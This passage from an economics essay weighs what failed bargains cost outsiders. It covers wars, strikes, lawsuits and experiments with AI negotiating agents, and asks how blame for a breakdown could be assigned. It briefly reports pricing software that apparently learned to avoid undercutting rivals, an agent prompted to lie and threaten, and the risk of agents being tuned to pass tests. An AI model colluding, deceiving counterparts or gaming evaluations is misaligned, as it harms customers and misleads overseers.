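The effect on countries that stay out of the war depends on trade. A country whose imports from the war zone were worth 3 per cent of its national output loses about 2 per cent of its output. A country that has negligible trade with the war zone and no border with it is largely unaffected. In any given year a country is about three times as likely to border a war as to host one, so even a modest loss to each neighbour can amount to a large total.

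A slump might cause a war rather than result from it. Federle and colleagues find signs of this for civil wars but not for wars between states. Earlier growth and inflation did not help to predict which countries would become battlefields, and the results barely changed when they kept only wars between states and dropped six in which short-term economic trouble seemed to have been a motive. The size of the loss is less certain. A 2024 draft of the same paper reported that output in neighbouring countries fell by more than 10 per cent over five years. That figure is for countries sorted by distance and the 2 per cent figure is for countries sorted by trade, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is still large.

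The parties are harder to separate from the outsiders here. The country that suffers most is usually one of the parties, but most of the people living in it did not choose the war. The damage can also fall far from either capital, as it did when Italy and the Ottoman Empire fought their war of 1911 mostly in what is now Libya. A government that expects to fight on someone else's land can leave the largest losses out of its calculations, although it still pays for its soldiers and weapons. Output figures also overstate how well such a country is doing, because weapons count as output even when they make nobody better off.

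Some effects on third countries are pecuniary. According to a summary from the German science news service idw, investors move assets from violent countries to more peaceful ones, so one country gains the capital another loses. Output in very distant countries could even rise, according to the 2024 draft. But the fall in output among close trading partners is mostly a real loss, because factories in the war zone stop making things those partners used and trade shrinks in both directions.

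### Deals that outsiders would rather see fail

All of these estimates compare a failed bargain with ordinary life: nurses at work, trains running, the government open, countries at peace. But the deal that would have prevented the failure might also have done some harm. In 1938 Britain, France, Germany and Italy postponed a war by a year by agreeing at Munich that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia, whose government was excluded from the talks.

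Price-fixing is a more ordinary case, and software can produce something similar. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted the software. The study doesn't show that the programs negotiated with each other, or that the owners wanted them to. But the pattern suggests that the programs learned not to undercut each other, in which case drivers would have been better off if the programs had failed to learn this.

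The published evidence probably makes failed bargains look worse for outsiders than they are on average. Economists can study strikes, shutdowns and wars because these have dates and leave records. But when two sellers try to fix prices and fall out, they leave hardly any trace, and their customers never learn that they were spared higher prices. Nobody has counted how often each kind of failure happens, so the claim that breakdowns harm outsiders on balance is uncertain.

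### Lawsuits, where the effect can go either way

A lawsuit often follows a failed attempt to settle, and it can help or harm people outside the dispute. Shavell (1999), in *The Level of Litigation*, identifies two effects that people ignore when deciding whether to sue. Ignoring the costs to the defendant and to the public, which pays for the courts, leads to too many lawsuits. But the prospect of being sued also makes people more careful, which protects others from harm, and ignoring this benefit leads to too few.

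Suppose a suit costs the victim $125 and the injurer another $125. If the victim has suffered $500 of harm that nobody could have prevented, the victim will sue, the two sides will spend $250, and nobody will be any safer. Now suppose the harm is $100 and the injurer could have prevented it by spending $1. The victim won't spend $125 to recover $100. The injurer knows this and doesn't spend the $1. If victims were willing to sue at a loss, injurers would spend the $1 and there would be no harm to sue over.

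In a fuller example, Shavell sets the cost of a suit at $5,000 for the victim, $8,000 for the injurer and $3,000 for the public. Victims sue whenever their harm is above $5,000. When precautions do little to prevent accidents, suits are worth their cost to society only if the harm is above $22,888, so a victim with $7,000 of harm sues even though society would be better off without the suit. When precautions work well, the threshold drops to $1,151, so a victim with $1,500 of harm doesn't sue even though society would be better off with the suit. The victim ignores $11,000 of the suit's cost, but the injurer pays $8,000 of that. Outsiders pay only the $3,000 of court costs, which has to be weighed against the value of deterrence.

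About 90 per cent of cases in American state courts end without a trial, because the parties settle or drop the case, or the court dismisses it. Shavell's 2026 paper *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* shows that settlement can strengthen deterrence, because the chance of a settlement may be the only thing that makes a claim worth bringing. It can also weaken deterrence, because a defendant agrees to settle only to pay less than a trial would cost.

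In Shavell's example, a court would award a victim $100,000. Preparing the case costs the victim $45,000, and a trial would cost the victim another $60,000 and the injurer $65,000. Without the option of settling, the victim would spend $45,000 on preparation to net $40,000 from the trial, so the victim doesn't sue and the injurer has no reason to be careful. If the two can settle, any sum between $40,000 and $165,000 is better for both than a trial. If they would agree on $90,000, the victim brings the claim, and injurers take care because they expect to pay that much for an accident.

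If preparation costs only $25,000, however, the victim would go to trial if necessary, so a ban on settlement would make the injurer pay $165,000 instead of $90,000, and injurers would be more careful. Trials can still be worse overall because they are so expensive. In another of Shavell's examples, the chance of an accident is 2.4 per cent with settlement and 1.9 per cent without it, but the total cost of precautions, accidents and lawyers is roughly $5,000 with settlement and $6,200 without. But in an extreme version, victims settle $100,000 claims for $90, injurers take no care, and society would be much better off if every case went to trial.

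So when agents bargain over legal claims, the size of the settlement matters to outsiders as well as whether there is one. Shavell finds that the best sum is the harm plus the victim's costs of preparing the case, as long as that does not exceed what the injurer would lose in a trial. A softer agent on the victim's side would settle more often but for less, which might leave future victims less protected. A softer agent on the injurer's side would pay more, which could push injurers towards the right level of care. According to Shavell's earlier article, taxing injurers who settle is a way to keep the savings from settlement without losing deterrence. But trials also produce rulings that guide other people and support public confidence in the courts by being open to watch, and the parties have little reason to value either benefit.

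### When is a breakdown a net harm to outsiders?

These cases suggest a test. Let L be what outsiders lose when a bargain fails, leaving out any money that merely passes from one outsider to another. Let G be what outsiders gain from the failure, which includes any harm the deal would have done them and any improvement in how people behave later. The outsiders' loss is then

E = L − G,

and the breakdown is a net harm to outsiders if E is positive. The comparison is with the deal that the parties would otherwise have made, not with a world in which they had no dispute.

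For the shutdown, L is at least the $11 billion of work that never got done, plus the costs that output figures miss. Late wages and late purchases mostly don't count toward L. G depends on what the politicians were fighting about. If they ended up with terms they could have agreed on in September, G is close to zero and E is clearly positive. If six weeks of refusal changed the law in a way that benefits the public, that benefit counts toward G, but it would have to be worth more than $11 billion to make E negative. People who disagree about the policy will disagree about the size of G.

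The answer is the opposite for price-fixing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two petrol stations together sell 500,000 litres a month at a profit of 5 cents a litre. If they agreed to raise prices by 5 cents, sales would fall to 450,000 litres and their joint profit would rise from €25,000 to €45,000. Drivers would pay €22,500 more for the petrol they still bought and lose about €1,250 more from trips they gave up. If the talks fail, L is zero, G is €23,750 and E is −€23,750.

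Most of that gain to drivers is money that would otherwise have gone to the stations. It still counts in E because the stations are parties to the bargain, but it cancels out in the sum of everyone's gains and losses. The stations lose a surplus of €20,000 when they fail to agree, so society gains only €3,750. A charge on every failed bargain would push the two stations towards the agreement that hurts drivers.

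The number of deaths makes the net harm from nurses' strikes seem more certain than it is. The 138 deaths come to almost three per strike. An average hospital in Gruber and Kleiner's sample admits about 10,200 patients a year, of whom about 190 die within ten days. If a strike led to better staffing that cut those deaths by 1.5 per cent for one year, the strike would save as many patients as it killed. Gruber and Kleiner raise the possibility of such long-run gains and cite work by Ash and Seago, who found fewer deaths from heart attacks in unionised hospitals. But that is evidence about unions, which settle most contracts without striking, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. G should include only improvements that the nurses could not have won without striking.

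## Do AI negotiators already have enough reason to avoid breakdown?

The case for restricting principals assumes that their own losses from breakdowns don't give them enough reason to avoid hard agents. Experiments with AI negotiators can test part of that assumption by measuring what a principal gains or loses by sending a harder agent.

### A tournament of negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, so the agents differed only in their prompts. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in its round in both roles,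 for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

The chair exercise resembles the supply example. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, so any price in between left both better off. A fixed price of $80 would have suited both sides every time, so private information need not have prevented a deal. The agents still failed to agree in 32 per cent of these negotiations, and each failure was a breakdown.

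The prompts made a large difference to how often agents reached a deal. The most reliable agent closed 86 per cent of its chair negotiations and the least reliable closed 40 per cent, although they faced almost exactly the same opponents. This supports the premise that principals' choice of agent affects how often bargains fail.

In the job and rental exercises, the agents had several terms to settle. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points from a deal and got 500 from an impasse. Agents reached a deal in 69 per cent of the job negotiations and 63 per cent of the rental ones. Pairs that agreed on a job contract earned a combined total of about 4,290 points, with little variation between deals, while pairs that failed got 1,000. A pair's combined score therefore depended almost entirely on whether they agreed.

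Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with the model. Neither trait is the same as conflict aversion, but warmth had similar effects. Warm agents reached more deals in all four exercises and took less for themselves per deal in three of them. In the rental exercise, an agent that scored 50 points higher for warmth earned roughly 90 points less per deal, but it failed less often and earned about 230 points more over all its negotiations.

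Dominance worked differently. In the chair exercise, agents with 50 extra points of dominance gained about $4 more per deal and $3 more per negotiation, on an average of about $28. According to the paper's text, dominance also raises the risk of impasse. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. But in the paper's main analysis, an agent's own dominance had no statistically significant effect on its deal rate in any of the four exercises. When the analysis included the other agent's traits, agents facing a dominant counterpart reached fewer deals, but only in the table exercise.

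So in this competition dominance mostly moved money from one principal to the other, which makes no difference to outsiders. The traits I have been calling hardness can therefore occur separately. An agent can press firmly for a better price without losing many deals, so a restriction aimed at assertive agents might protect the firms they bargain with while doing little for the hospital.

### Hardness that does not pay

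One entrant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt told it to lie, threaten and never show weakness. In one negotiation, it was selling the chair and the buyer offered $120, which would have given it the whole surplus. It held out for $140, the buyer went to the shop, and the agent got only the shop's $40. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from the agent, and it had so many impasses that it struggled to claim any value.

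"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was prompted to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get a better price. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. One buyer's agent agreed to pay it $126 for the chair and a small cushion, though the shop charged $120 for a similar chair. Unless the cushion was worth $6, that buyer would have done better without a deal, so a higher deal rate isn't always good for both principals.

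Some conflict aversion benefits an agent's own principal. Adding another invented agent to the earlier worked example can show how far this goes. Suppose a ruthless agent facing a soft one wins 70 per cent of the surplus when they agree, but they fail to agree 40 per cent of the time. Its principal can expect 42, compared with 49 from a soft agent and 58.5 from a hard one, so no well-informed principal would send the ruthless agent against a soft one. This also benefits outsiders, whose expected loss is 24 with the ruthless agent and only 6 with the hard one.

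Replacing the hard agent with the soft one would cut the outsiders' loss again, from 6 to 1.2, but it would also reduce the principal's payoff by 9.5. A principal who considers only its own payoff won't choose this extra conflict aversion. The claim that principals underinvest in conflict aversion is about this second step, whereas evidence that ruthless agents lose money is relevant only to the first.

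The chair results suggest that the most profitable agents still bargained hard. The agent that claimed the most averaged $49 per negotiation, counting failures as zero. No agent closed more than 86 per cent of its chair negotiations, so this agent must have averaged at least $57 per deal, compared with $40 from an even split.

### Whether principals buy the conflict aversion that pays

Principals may not choose warmth without outside pressure, even if it benefits them. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the prompts of 157 people who entered both rounds and found that, after seeing how their first agents had performed, the entrants made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. They did this even though the judges also scored agents on the impression they left on their counterparts, which a firm might not reward.

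This mistake may come from inexperience. A firm that negotiates thousands of contracts can measure which agents earn the most, and a vendor can do the same across all its customers. But until they learn, breakdowns will be more common than is good even for the principals themselves, and information about which agents earn the most might help more than a charge on breakdowns would.

The results also roughly measure the gain to the other side that a principal leaves out when it considers only its own. In the rental exercise, making an agent 50 points warmer was associated with a gain of about 230 points for its own principal and about 325 for the other side. The other side also gained more in the other three exercises. As in the equations for hardness, much of the benefit of a softer agent goes to the other side.

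These figures are correlations. The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. One entry, "Loser", scored 0 on both traits, but its poor results are weak evidence about the effect of coldness because its prompt instructed the model to be the worst negotiator possible.

A tournament average also can't show whether principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. That depends on whether a soft agent or a hard agent does better against a hard one, but the published averages cover the whole field, including agents that no sensible principal would send. Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release all the transcripts, which would let others work out the results for each pairing. Even then, the answer might not hold for other agents. *Agentic markets*, a paper on AI in commerce, cautions that agents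 built on language models do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies, and that their performance depends heavily on prompting and setting.

The model was also weak by current standards. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on scenarios from an MBA negotiation course and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students. A stronger model would probably not turn down $120 for a chair it could otherwise sell for $40. Better models may therefore prevent many of the breakdowns caused by poor negotiating, but they would not prevent those caused by private information or by principals choosing agents that bargain hard.

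### When a refusal costs only a turn

An experiment at Google DeepMind seems to support the opposite conclusion, since its most aggressive agents did best. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with purpose-built Bayesian agents, which estimate what the other players want and update the estimate after every move.

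They played in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as nine blue chips for nine red, and the other two accepted or refused. The game ended after nine proposals, and the people received their gains in cash.

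The Bayesian groups captured 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible gains. People and GPT-4o captured 54 to 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 per cent. The Bayesian agents typically asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused. People tended to offer equal numbers of chips. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. Some of these deals came too early and used up chips that the agents could have traded for more later.

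Each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents did well among themselves, not at the expense of people or language models. The result therefore doesn't show that hard agents beat soft ones. A refusal also did the agents little harm, because it used up only one turn out of nine and gave every player some information about what the others wanted. By contrast, when the supply contract lapses, the hospital runs short even if the two firms have learned a lot about each other.

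The Bayesian agents also bargained hard only when making offers, and they accepted any offer that left them better off. Their willingness to accept matters more to outsiders than their hard offers, since an agent can open with an extreme demand and still take a worthwhile deal before the contract runs out. Qian and colleagues warn that frequent refusals could do harm where the parties deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect.

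Principals also cannot count on language models to be generous by default. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of four such models with human negotiators, reports that the models took positions at the extremes of the range of possible deals, regardless of their bargaining power. It also reports that better models did not negotiate better, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results in *PieArena*. The tests used different tasks and prompts, so a principal would have to test an agent on the kind of contract it will negotiate to know how hard it bargains.

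### Agents that help the other side

Some AI negotiators benefit the people they trade with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the same chip game in groups of three. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate made the move itself. All three used the same language model, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

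Groups with access to the Delegate gained more, by about 8 per cent of the largest possible gains. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent after correcting for testing three kinds of help, so the evidence is only suggestive. The Advisor and the Coach made no detectable difference. Counterparts who were not using the Delegate also gained 21.6 per cent more when facing it, because it made better offers.

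Yet when asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44 per cent of players chose the Advisor and only 19 per cent the Delegate. About a third of those with access to the Delegate never used it to make an offer. Many players wanted to keep control, and those with an Advisor often changed or ignored good suggestions. Time pressure may have contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the model used about ten of them, leaving less time to think about advice.

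The externality here is positive, but it benefited other traders in the game, not outsiders. The third player in each trade was the closest to an outsider, because their later options depended on which chips the other two had exchanged. But that player could also make offers and share in the gains.

### How the answer depends on the setting

Conflict aversion seems to benefit an agent most when there are several terms to settle. In the rental exercise, warmth raised an agent's earnings and dominance had no clear effect. In the chair exercise, where the agents bargained only over price, 50 points of dominance were worth about as much as 50 points of warmth. A principal renewing a contract therefore has more to gain from an assertive agent when only the price is open than when delivery dates and volumes are also negotiable.

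The risk of breakdown also depends on the balance of power. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, points out in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side treats it badly. This could apply to suppliers of Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, which MIT Sloan names as companies that use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, because a small supplier may depend too much on such a customer to walk away. A cold agent would then cost the buyer little and cause few breakdowns, and the supplier would bear most of the harm. Outsiders are in more danger when both sides can walk away without much loss but a breakdown would seriously harm someone else, as in the supply example.

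Repeated dealings could make breakdown either less or more likely. A firm that expects to meet the same supplier next year has a reason to avoid a bitter impasse now, but it may also want a reputation for never giving in, like Schelling's insurance company. The MIT competition tested only one-off negotiations, and the chip games gave players no lasting reputation to protect.

Copyright licensing could be harder than any of these experiments. If an AI developer's agent needs licences from nearly all of many publishers' agents for a collection to be worth much, the talks might end in deadlock. This is a conjecture based on Rasmusen's result that extra bargainers make breakdown more likely. If the developer can do without any particular publisher, the publishers have to compete for its money, and an agent that bargains hard may lose the sale to one that asks for less. None of the experiments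 tested either kind of bargain.

The experiments also did not measure losses to outsiders, because nobody outside the games had anything at stake. In the rental results, fifty points of warmth brought the two principals about 555 points between them, nearly all of it from avoiding impasses. If each impasse had cost outsiders as much as it cost the principals, outsiders would have gained about another 555, and the principal choosing the agent would have received only about a fifth of the total benefit. That principal would still have gained, and so would have had reason enough to choose the warmer agent. The outsiders' losses would affect which agent is best only beyond the point where extra warmth stops benefiting the agent's own principal, and the experiments do not show where that point lies.

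## Can anyone tell how much harm a breakdown did, and which agent caused it?

Suppose a public body wants the two firms in the supply example to pay for the hospital's loss. It would have to find out four things:

- whether any price would have left both firms better off;
- whether the contract lapsed because an agent was too hard, or because the agents could only guess at each other's limits;
- how much of the blame belongs to each agent, when either could have saved the contract by giving way;
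- how much outsiders lost, leaving out pecuniary effects and subtracting what other people gained.

When negotiations between people break down, often nobody can tell how much harm was done or who caused it. A common-sense objection to restricting the principals of AI agents is that the same is true for them, but some of the answers are easier to get for AI agents because they leave records, and researchers can test them under controlled conditions or run the same negotiation again.

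### Was there a deal to be had?

From the outside, an impasse that prevented a workable deal looks the same as one where no deal was possible. If 100 supply negotiations end in impasse, there might be 60 in which some price would have suited both firms. In the other 40, the distributor had found another manufacturer that would sell it the same fluid for less than the first one would accept, so no price would have suited both firms and no hospital ran short.

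Suppose the public body charges $600,000 for every impasse, split equally between the two firms. If the firms keep bargaining as before, they pay $60 million, of which $24 million comes from the 40 pairs that bargained properly and hurt nobody.

Some of those pairs would sign bad deals to avoid the charge. If the manufacturer needs $4.7 million and the distributor could buy elsewhere for $4.6 million, a deal at $4.65 million costs each of them $50,000, which is less than the $300,000 each would otherwise be charged. Together they lose $100,000 without preventing any harm. If the gap between the two prices ranges evenly from nothing to $1 million across the 40 cases, 24 pairs would sign deals like this, losing $7.2 million in total, and the other 16 would pay $9.6 million in charges.

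The charge looks better if the hospitals would have run short in those cases too. A deal at $4.65 million would then cost the firms $100,000 and save a hospital $600,000. Society would gain, although the two firms would be paying for a shortage that neither agent caused by bargaining badly. The size of the charge should therefore depend on what outsiders lost, even though blame depends heavily on whether a deal was possible.

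A figure of 40 in 100 is plausible. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars that had failed to reach the seller's secret reserve price at auction. About 35 per cent of the negotiations failed. Larsen used the auction bids to infer what buyers would pay, and sellers' responses to the auction price to put bounds on what they would accept. He estimated that the buyer valued the car more than the seller did in just over half of the failures, and that no price would have suited both sides in the rest.

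*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) estimates that at least 37 per cent of worthwhile deals on eBay fail for the median product. This is only a lower bound, and under the paper's weakest assumptions the possible range is too wide to be useful. Both studies estimate how often worthwhile deals fail, but don't identify which ones. That may be enough for a policy that treats similar negotiations alike, but not for billing a particular pair of firms.

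A platform could ask principals to submit their limits confidentially before talks begin. eBay already lets sellers set hidden prices at which it automatically accepts or declines offers, and Freyberger and Larsen used these to check their estimates. But eBay's sellers faced no charge for a breakdown. If breakdowns incurred a charge but impasses did not, the manufacturer would rather submit a limit of $4.7 million than $4.4 million, so that a failure to agree would look unavoidable. If the platform then held the agent to that limit, the agent would have to refuse every price between the two, and the exemption for impossible deals would cause breakdowns.

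An agent's written instructions are not a reliable guide either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. They point out that the patience a principal writes into a prompt need not match what delay costs it. The patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the surplus, so principals have a good reason to misstate their interests in their agents' instructions, even if nobody will audit them.

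Liang and Xu also found that a signed contract does not always benefit both sides. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Charging for every impasse would be especially risky for principals whose agents already have trouble recognising a loss.

### Tests in which the researchers set the limits

In a test, researchers can set both sides' limits. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models haggle over a single price with a computer program. At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a secret limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules, with some randomness, then determine its offers, and a language model only puts them into words. The model under test sees the offers and messages and has up to ten rounds to reach a deal.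 The researchers see everything, so they know whether a deal was possible.

Each model played 1,800 negotiations. In 600 of them the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. Twelve of the 13 models never reached a deal in these cases, and the other did so once. Where a deal was possible, 12 models reached one at least 95 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o-mini did so only 52 per cent of the time. All the agents in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the high breakdown rates there may reflect a weak model more than the effect principals' choices would have today.

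Scores like these can show when a principal could reduce the harm to outsiders without earning less. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 each won about 69 per cent of the available surplus, counting failures as zero, but GLM-5.1 failed to close 4.9 per cent of the possible deals, compared with 0.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A principal who cared only about earnings would have no reason to prefer either, but outsiders would face seven times as many breakdowns with GLM-5.1.

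The test can also help to separate bad judgement from unavoidable uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues ran the same negotiations under three conditions. In the first, the model had to infer the other side's situation from its offers and messages. In the second, they gave it the correct probabilities, which are the best inference anyone could draw from the evidence so far. In the third, they told it the other side's limit, urgency and stance. They compared all three with the best policy they could calculate. Any improvement from having the correct probabilities measures poor inference, any further improvement from knowing the truth measures unavoidable uncertainty, and any remaining gap from the best policy measures a failure to act well on what the model knows.

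GPT-4o-mini still had 98 per cent of its lost earnings even after it knew the truth. For Claude Opus 4.6, 18 per cent of the loss came from poor inference, 53 per cent from uncertainty and 29 per cent from failing to act well. A public body would have to repeat the exercise counting breakdowns instead of lost earnings. It would also have to decide whether an agent that fails to act on what it knows is bargaining hard or is just incompetent, though the hospital runs short in either case.

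When people bargain, uncertainty is not always the main cause of loss. Larsen estimated that in the used-car market, private information alone would cost only $9 to $59 per negotiation under the best possible procedure. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by a further $223 to $1,123. Larsen does not attribute this larger loss to stubborn negotiators, because the back-and-forth format or the habits of the market could also explain it.

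It is unclear how well such results carry over to real use. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with price histories for 831 Amazon products, and the ranking of 11 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order). But the models still faced the same program, and the researchers have not yet validated the results for bargaining over several terms. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, the program's rules punish quick concessions and reward holding firm, so soft agents might do better against a different program. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) fixes a simulated buyer's valuation, patience and readiness to walk away in much the same way. Comparing agents across several such tests would show how much their results depend on the opponent.

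How a firm sets up its agent also matters. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can shift with the model and its configuration, as deal rates did with the prompt in the MIT competition. A test of the underlying model is therefore weak evidence of how a particular firm's agent will behave. Firms also add cost checks, approval steps and human sign-off, which could stop a bad deal or delay a good one. Liang and Xu deliberately left these out. A firm that knows the test can also tune its agent to pass, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

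### Logs and reruns

Tests measure how an agent tends to behave, but an investigator trying to find out why one contract lapsed would start with the log of the talks. The log might show that the manufacturer's agent refused four offers in a row, but a cautious agent might have done the same if it had good reason to expect a better offer.

Some systems log the agent's written reasoning, which may show whether it knew that a deal was possible. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents' reasoning reflected this accurately from early on, but they did not reliably get better terms. An agent can therefore understand the other side and still bargain badly without intending to hold out.

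Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to an earlier point, change one thing and let it continue. In the supply case, an investigator could rerun the talks from the morning of the last day, 100 times with the manufacturer's original agent and 100 times with a softer one. If the contract lapsed 80 times with the original and 30 times with the softer agent, the original agent's harder bargaining would account for 50 of the 80 lapses. Nobody can run this test on human negotiators such as those in Central Suffolk, who can't go back to 30 June 1999 with different temperaments and no memory of the strike.

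*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software for this kind of rerun. The software keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, then reruns the agent from that step many times to see how often the result changes. The step that did the visible damage is often not the decisive one. A customer-service agent that wrongly issues a refund, for instance, has usually decided to do so a step earlier. On one benchmark, language models that read the transcript without rerunning any steps found the decisive step only about 14 per cent of the time.

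Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so a harmless opening remark can look important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a fresh decision still makes a detectable difference. In a negotiation, that would be the agent's last chance to save the deal.

Reruns can mislead, however. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an automated task at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The task used tools that failed at random. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the saved files left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers recorded it, every copy matched the original run. None of the differences changed the final result, but an investigator who saw five identical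 reruns might well have assumed that they reproduced the original.

Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input even with their randomness set to zero. The investigator can then only estimate how often the contract would have lapsed, but can still compare 80 lapses with 30. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes, and left out real tools whose actions have consequences elsewhere. An agent that emailed other suppliers during the talks would be hard to rerun faithfully, because the suppliers' replies might differ.

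The investigator would also need both agents, which belong to different firms. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. Each firm can record its own side, but it may not want a competitor or customer to run its agent 100 times, since that would reveal how much the agent will concede. A platform that hosts the talks, or a public body with legal powers, would be better placed to hold both agents in confidence.

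### One loss, two agents

Suppose the reruns show that the supply contract would have gone through if either firm had used a soft agent. The hospital would have lost nothing if only the manufacturer's agent had been replaced, so the manufacturer seems responsible for the whole $600,000. The same reasoning makes the distributor responsible for the full amount too, so the two firms together would be billed for twice the loss.

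The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint cost, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, we start with two soft agents, replace them with the hard ones one at a time, and record how much each replacement adds to the loss. The first replacement adds nothing and the second adds $600,000, whether the manufacturer's agent or the distributor's is replaced first. Each firm's share is its average over the two orders, or $300,000.

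The shares can also be unequal. Suppose the manufacturer's agent would have lost the contract half the time even against a soft opponent, while the distributor's agent would have lost it only against a hard one. The manufacturer's agent then adds $300,000 on average when it comes first and $600,000 when it comes second, so its share is the midpoint, $450,000. The share of the distributor's agent is the remaining $150,000. These figures are only as reliable as the reruns, and they depend on which soft agent the investigator uses for comparison.

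Dividing the harm fairly doesn't necessarily give principals the right incentives. In the earlier example, outsiders can expect to lose 1.2 when both agents are soft, 6 when one is hard and 18 when both are. Two hard agents therefore add 16.8, and the Shapley value assigns half of that, 8.4, to each principal. A principal that switched to a soft agent would reduce outsiders' expected loss by 12 but save itself only 8.4. If a hard agent were worth 10 more to that principal than a soft one, it would keep the hard agent. Charging each principal 12 would correct this, but the public body would then collect 24 for an added loss of 16.8.

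Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved that this sort of conflict is hard to escape. They list four things one might want from a method of dividing blame:

- it hands out exactly the whole loss;
- it gives equal shares to agents that contributed equally;
- it gives nothing to an agent that contributed nothing;
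- it never raises an agent's share because that agent performed better.

No method meets all four requirements. The Shapley value meets the first three, so it must sometimes penalise an improvement. In one of their experiments, two agents steered the same figure across a grid, and one could override the other. The Shapley value did not assign the overriding agent the least blame when it acted on an accurate picture of its partner.

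The agents in the proof share a single goal, unlike a buyer and a seller, so it doesn't apply directly to bargaining. But the arithmetic of the worked example leads to a similar choice. A public body will want shares that add up to the loss if its aim is to compensate outsiders, but it may have to charge more than that if it wants better agents. Courts have their own rules for dividing such losses.

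Uncertainty makes it even harder to divide the blame. When Triantafyllou and colleagues worked from a single best guess about how the agents behave, the method typically assigned an agent too much blame. They could avoid this by giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence, but that left part of the loss unassigned.

### What outsiders lost

Better records of the talks do not help to measure the hospital's loss, because the loss happens outside the talks. Researchers can instead estimate the total harm across many cases, as Gruber and Kleiner did in the strike studies when they estimated the extra deaths across 50 strikes. They could not tell which patients would otherwise have lived, or how many died because of one particular strike.

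Climate policy has long relied on averages of this kind. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage that one more tonne of emissions does to everyone. *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) collects 14,152 published estimates from 446 papers. The most common values lie between $75 and $100 per tonne of carbon, but a minority of very high estimates raises the mean to around $400. About 1 per cent imply that emissions do more good than harm.

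Despite this range, the US government used the figure for more than two decades to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules, according to the reporter Lisa Friedman. The latest official value was $190 per ton of carbon dioxide (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Tol's mean converts to roughly $109 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of the gas. *Conceptual winsorizing* (2025) argues that policy should use the mean of many studies because the true figure is uncertain.

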